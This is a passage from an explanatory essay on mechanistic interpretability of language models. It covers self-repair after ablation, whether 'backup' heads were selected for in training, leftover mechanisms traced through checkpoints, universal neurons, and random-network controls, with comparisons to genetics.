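Trying combinations at random isn't a dependable substitute. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads that seemed to explain GPT-2's behaviour on these sentences. To check for missing parts, they chose some of the 26 and removed them from both the full model and a version in which only the 26 worked. If the explanation was complete, the two should have had similar margins afterwards. The margins were similar when the researchers removed heads at random or removed a whole category. But when they built up a combination one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09,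 or 87% of the original margin.

### Repair without a replacement

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the model's preferred answer. Late layers of neurons, which often lower that score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

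Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it, though dropout could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change expected from losing the head's direct contribution:

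self-repair = actual change − expected change

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several kinds of model showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens removing the head raised the score.

Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. It is the reverse of what entropy neurons do: removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, and no later head or neuron changes its output, then:

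change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × expected change

If the original score is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% difference in the divisor has hidden more than half of the 0.5 loss. The same rescaling applies to every other token's score, so nothing has replaced the information the head supplied.

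Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head contributed most. Elsewhere they give 30% as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they warn against treating the figure as precise. The importance of normalisation also depends on the case. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, GPT-2's backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

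Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last layer. The neurons differed between prompts, and in one small model no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

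Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the difference between the answers. They then changed this signal gradually instead of removing it, and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the right answer:

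contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, while a and γ are constants for each part. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure should show a sudden jump, but the researchers found roughly straight lines. For 68 of the 81 parts the slope was clearly different from zero, and it was negative for 52. Seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2's name task followed the same pattern, and all seven had negative slopes.

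This is good evidence that much compensation happens when an existing force weakens. It is less conclusive evidence against sudden switches, because the lines are averages over hundreds of statements. If a part switched on at a different signal strength for each statement, the average could still look like a line. The researchers also chose the 81 parts because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so other parts may behave differently.

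Layers often counteract each other even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added in five of the seven model families studied. The reversal grows with the size of the previous layer's output, so removing a layer also removes some of the correction the next layer would have made. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this reversal can't explain its backup name movers.

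### Removing five heads, then the whole group

Induction heads help a model copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the score of the token that followed it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested copying by giving models a sequence of 128 random tokens, repeated once. The second half should be much easier to predict, and the drop in loss from the first half to the second measures how well the model copies.

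Wang removed the five heads that behaved most like induction heads, then the wider group they belonged to. To find the groups, Wang had compared the weights of every pair of heads to see which could most easily pass information to which. The figures show how much of the copying ability each removal destroyed:

| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | As many heads from outside the group |
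|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the model did worse on the repeated half than on the first. The medium and large GPT-2 models lost less than 5% of their copying ability without the five heads, so a researcher who stopped there might have called those heads unimportant.

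Wang attributes the larger losses to redundancy. A result from GPT-2 small strongly supports this. Removing a head that attends to the previous token caused a 1.9% loss on its own, and removing 24 other members of the group caused a 13.5% loss. Removing all 25 together caused a 72.9% loss, nearly five times the sum of the two separate losses.

The five induction heads fit a different row of the first table. In GPT-2 small, the losses from removing them and from removing the rest of the group separately add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from removing the whole group together. This suggests a chain in which earlier heads prepare information that the induction heads need. In GPT-2 medium, the separate losses add up to 80.1%, less than the joint loss of 93.4%, which suggests some redundancy. But most of the joint loss occurs even with the five heads in place, so they can't cover for the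 others. Many heads may share the copying, with the five doing only a small part of it.

The result for Pythia-2.8B is also harder to interpret than it appears from the last column. When Wang removed a comparison set of the same size as the group and from the same layers, copying fell by 90.5%. But these layers had too few other heads, so half of the comparison set came from the group itself. The heads in the last column avoid this overlap but come from different layers. Neither comparison shows whether this particular group matters or whether removing any large set of heads from those layers would have the same effect.

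### Is a backup there to be a backup?

A head that takes over after an ablation has a causal role in the damaged model, but that doesn't show that training favoured it for this purpose. If the head affected predictions only when other heads were missing, and they were never missing during training, it would never have changed the loss. Gradient descent would then not have favoured it, and weight decay would have shrunk its weights.

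Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no heads have been removed. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. In support of this, the backups began to copy the name when they were given the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. If so, the name "backup" reflects the heads' role in one experiment more than what they learned to do in training.

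McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break part of a network during training. The ability to compensate would then lower the loss, so training could favour it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model and deliberately damaging parts of only one during training. If only that copy developed strong compensation, it would be plausible that training selected for compensation because it protects against failure.

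Selection can't easily preserve a gene that is only a backup. Suppose that one person in 100,000 inherits a broken version of a gene and would die without a backup. A second gene whose only use was to save those people would improve average survival by 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the smallest advantage that selection can act on in humans. Mutations that disable the backup would probably spread by drift. Selection could preserve it in a species with an effective population of 100 million, or if the backup also protected against a more frequent problem, such as cells making too little of a protein by chance.

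Genetic compensation doesn't look well designed for replacing lost genes either. Fragments of RNA trigger it, so it doesn't start when the whole gene is gone, even though the need is just as great. It can also make a mutant's condition worse, depending on which genes it affects (*Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element*). Selection might still have favoured it if the mutations that trigger it are common and the response usually helps. To find out, biologists would need to compare many natural mutations, including those where the response does harm. Harmful cases are easier to miss, because researchers are most likely to notice compensation when a mutant is unexpectedly healthy.

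## Comparing checkpoints, training runs and untrained networks

Ablating the finished model can't show whether training ever favoured a head for its work as a backup, because that is a question about the head's past. The researcher Naomi Saphra thinks the same is true of many claims about trained networks. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed.

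### Leftovers that look like working parts

Early in training, language models mostly predict a word from the few words before it. They pick up more complex patterns of language only later. Saphra argues that a finished network may therefore contain leftovers, like the human tailbone, that were useful at an earlier stage. It may also contain side effects of training that were never useful, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. A researcher could find a clear pattern in either and mistake it for part of how the model works.

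*To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview with Saphra, gives one example. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. When researchers stopped a network from developing these selective neurons, its performance improved, even though such neurons seem useful for classification.

Ablation may not show whether a part is a leftover, because removing a useless part could still harm the model. Saphra explains why in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Suppose that early in training a head learns to raise the score of the right word. The model then develops a better way to find that word, and the head's signal becomes noise. Gradient descent could shrink the head, but it could also train a later neuron to cancel the noise. Removing the head could then hurt performance, because the neuron would still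 be correcting for noise that was gone.

Suppose the right word would score 5 without either part, and its nearest rival 4. The head adds 3 to the right word's score and the neuron subtracts 3. Removing only the head lowers the score to 2, so the model outputs the rival. Removing both parts leaves the score at 5. Like the antitoxin gene, the head looks essential, although the pair contributes nothing. Unlike the second gear in the imaginary clock, the head does no useful work once the model has replaced it.

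Saphra suggests the entangled head as a possibility but gives no confirmed example. Weight decay should gradually remove such a pair, because shrinking both parts together doesn't change the loss. An entangled leftover is therefore more likely if its replacement developed late in training, leaving little time for decay.

Ablation can also lead to the opposite mistake. Removing a trait from the finished model may make no difference, even though the model could not have reached its final state without it. Saphra compares such a trait to webbing, which an animal may need for gliding before its descendants can develop wings. Saphra proposes repeating the analysis on several checkpoints, but accepts that showing what a trait causes takes an experiment as well as watching the trait develop.

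### Heads that track grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tried this approach on a well-known trait of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head may link "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another may link it to its object, "nests".

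The researchers measured the trait by taking the best head for each kind of relation and counting how often its strongest attention fell on the right word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

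They first compared 25 finished models that differed only in their random starting point. Models with more of the trait had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. Taken alone, this suggests that the specialised heads are a side effect of training. But if the true correlation were 0.4, a study of only 25 models would fail to detect it about half the time. The models may also have differed too little to reveal a correlation, since all of them had developed the trait.

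In checkpoints from three new training runs, the trait jumped at about 20,000 steps, and the loss fell steeply over the next 10,000. The BLiMP score began to climb just after the trait levelled off. This sequence suggests that grammatical ability depends on the heads, but some other change in the model could have caused both jumps, one slightly later than the other.

To find out, Chen and colleagues changed what the model learned to minimise:

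new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

For each linked pair of words, they counted the highest attention that any head gave it. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Treatment of the trait | Ordinary loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
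| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the researchers suppressed the trait, neither jump occurred and the model's grammar stayed poor. When they rewarded it, both jumps came earlier. These results are by far the strongest evidence of the three, and someone who saw only them would probably conclude that the heads are necessary for grammar. They may also explain why the 25 models showed no correlation. In the models trained with the reward, grammar started to improve before the trait had finished rising, so a moderate amount of the trait may be enough.

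Calling the specialised heads necessary is still too strong, because the suppressed model kept 17 of the ordinary model's 24 points above the 50% that guessing would score on BLiMP. The penalty also discouraged every head in every layer from attending to grammatically linked words, so it may have deprived the model of useful information as well as of specialised heads. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure could be responsible.

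The experiment also doesn't show that the finished model still uses the heads. A model might need them only while it learns grammar. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where selective neurons were necessary only early in training. To check, researchers could let BERT learn grammar normally, then impose the penalty and continue training. If its grammar survived, the heads would be either needed only during learning or replaceable.

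The last row of the table shows that a useful trait can also interfere with other learning. When the researchers suppressed the trait, the model began to improve in another way at about 6,000 steps, apparently by relying more on distant words. A short period of suppression seems to have given the model some of this benefit and still left it with the grammar heads, though the advantage faded with longer training. When suppression continued much beyond 6,000 steps, the trait never rose sharply as it usually does, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Two models with the same design and data can therefore end up with different parts because of differences in the first few per cent of training.

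### Watching a network discard old machinery

In very small networks, researchers have seen training remove parts that the model had replaced. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

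The network soon got every training pair right by memorising the answers, but it failed on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For the pair a and b, the score of each possible answer c is approximately:

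score of c = sum over five values of k of α_k × cos[2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113]

The five values of k are frequencies, which set how many times the numbers wrap around the circle, and each α_k is a constant. The five cosines all reach their maximum when c is the right answer and mostly cancel out at other values of c.

Because memorised answers don't follow this pattern, the researchers could track the two methods separately. They removed the five frequencies from the output at each checkpoint and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network didn't need them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them increasingly, although its results with the frequencies left in hardly changed on either training pairs or new ones. The new method was therefore nearly complete before anyone could have detected it from the network's answers.

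The sudden improvement came between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, in what Nanda and colleagues call the clean-up phase. Weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new method on new pairs, and the total size of the weights fell sharply. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights, the network never learned to solve new pairs.

This is good evidence that a network can keep mechanisms it has replaced for thousands of steps, and that training can remove them. But clean-up is probably much slower in a language model. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 700 epochs, and would shrink to about 1% of its size during the clean-up phase. With the language-model settings used earlier and a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, a weight that stopped being useful halfway through the 100,000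 steps would still be at 69% of its size at the end. We should therefore expect large models to contain leftovers from the later part of training.

Part of the small network's output also seems to be a side effect. At the end of training, removing everything except the five frequencies from the output lowered the network's already tiny loss by 70%. Weight decay would have eliminated unused weights long before then, so the removed part is probably a by-product of the new method rather than a trace of the old one.

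Whether a method is superseded also depends on the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work that explains grokking as a competition between methods, in which weight decay favours whichever achieves a low loss with smaller weights. Memorising a small enough data set takes smaller weights than the general method does. The explanation therefore correctly predicted that a network that had learned the general method could go back to memorising if it was trained further on such a data set.

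### Abilities that appear in the first 2% of training

Developers rarely publish checkpoints of their largest models, so most recent studies of this kind use small, open models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tracked the heads that copy earlier text in three models with about a billion active parameters. These heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. Heads that attend mainly to the first token formed later, which is evidence against the idea that all such heads are left over from the untrained network.

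In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the model's internal vectors for the word with people's ratings of how related the two uses are. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, came close to its final performance by training step 2,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, two heads in its third layer began to attend strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Ablating these heads made the model worse at the task.

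The researchers then tested the heads on harder sentences, which had extra words between the adjective and the noun, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", or a verb in place of the adjective. The heads in the small model did poorly, so "attends to an adjective just before the noun" may describe them better than "works out what the noun means". Several heads in a model with 410 million parameters did much better on these tests.

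Matching a head to an ability because they appear at the same time is risky when many abilities are improving at once. Xu's copying heads and the heads in the small Pythia model all appeared in roughly the first 2% of training, when many other abilities also improved greatly. Shared timing is much better evidence when the ability appears at an unusual point in training, or when changing when one appears also changes when the other does, as in the BERT experiment.

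### Neurons that recur in separate training runs

Researchers can also train the same model several times from different random weights and see which parts appear every time. Gurnee and colleagues did this with five versions of GPT-2. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest match in each of the other models. Some resemblance is inevitable among so many neurons, so they subtracted a baseline:

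excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons

They called a neuron universal if this figure, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 met this standard, compared with 4.2% in the small version. Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a single word or letter, and others to a topic such as medicine.

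Recurrence across the five models is closer to convergent evolution than to conservation between species, although recurrence and conservation are both judged by comparing a match with the level expected by chance. Species inherited their shared DNA from a common ancestor, whereas each model developed its neurons from its own random weights. In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same structure independently, as many mammals may have done with the appendix.

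Convergence can be good evidence of usefulness, but here it has a weakness that conservation lacks, because the five models had the same design, training text and optimiser. If any of these tends to produce a useless neuron, it will do so in all five. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in one model that responded to the marker at the start of a text. That looks more like a consequence of the design than 105 separate uses for the marker.

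*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five small GPT-2 models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and more than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions a lot, while zeroing other neurons had very little effect.

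The last result is hard to interpret. The paper describes the comparison group in one place as a control and in another as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the neurons. I doubt that GPT-2 could perform almost as well without that many, so the control group was probably much smaller. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than others in their layer, so zeroing them would disturb the model more even if the two groups were equally useful.

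If a neuron doesn't recur in other training runs, that is very weak evidence that it does nothing. Xu trained a model of 51 million parameters six times, on children's stories with an occasional secret code to remember. All six versions learned to recall the code, but each used different attention heads. In one version, removing four heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. The first four were essential to that version even though they didn't recur in the others. Similarly, regulatory DNA can be functional even when it is poorly conserved across species.

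Gurnee and colleagues also found many universal neurons with near duplicates in the same model. They suggested that the duplicates might be "vestigial remnants" that were useful earlier in training. They thought it more likely that the duplicates differ on rare inputs, or that the model averages several imperfect detectors, because very few pairs had nearly identical weights. Checkpoints could help decide between these explanations, because removing a remnant should do more harm at an early checkpoint than at the end of training.

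### Untrained networks as a control

A pattern that appears in every training run might also appear without training. Researchers can check this by applying the same analysis to a network with random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control to check the units that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Researchers often judge these units by having a language model describe what makes each one fire, then testing whether the description predicts when the unit fires on new text. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found concepts the original model uses.

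The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores. The scores did fall to around chance, as they should have, when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that no information about the word remained.

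Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it, and a random network can pass much of it on. A unit that fires only on the word "weather" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about weather. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. So the autoencoders had found something that training produced, but the usual score didn't reveal it. The difference was clearer in small models, where trained networks scored noticeably better than random ones.

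This result resembles the activity of reversed human DNA in yeast. In both cases, a system with no relevant history passed a test that researchers had taken as a sign of function. As Heap and colleagues say, this doesn't show that the units found in trained models are meaningless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a general statistical test. The title refers to an experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some were bound to pass by chance. The paper proposes running any method of interpretation on B random networks as well as on the real one, and calculating:

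p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors:

| What the probe tries to read | Better than guessing? | Better than 100 random networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (BERT) | Yes, in every layer | In no layer |
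| Parts of speech (BERT) | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Where a named place is (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Yes | Clearly so only in the final layers |

The first row is compatible with BERT using information about whether a review is favourable. Words such as "terrible" already carry that information, and it remains detectable after passing through random layers. A probe that finds it in layer 6 therefore gives little reason to think that layer 6 helped produce it.

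A fully random network is the wrong control for some claims, such as the claim that a part is left over from earlier in training. It has never learned anything, so it can't contain leftovers, just as scrambled DNA lacks the decayed transposable elements of real junk. The paper lists several alternatives, including partly trained checkpoints and models in which only one block has random weights. A checkpoint is the best control for a suspected leftover. If removing a head does serious harm at 20,000 steps and none at 500,000, tested on the same varied texts, the head has probably lost a use it once had, unless other heads have since learned to do the same job.

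Resetting a single part could help show whether training gave it anything useful. Pythia's developers published the model's weights from before training, so a researcher can restore one head's original weights and leave the rest of the trained model unchanged. The restored head would add some noise, so a higher loss wouldn't prove that the trained head was useful. But if the loss stayed the same across many kinds of text, the model could predict that text without anything the head had learned.
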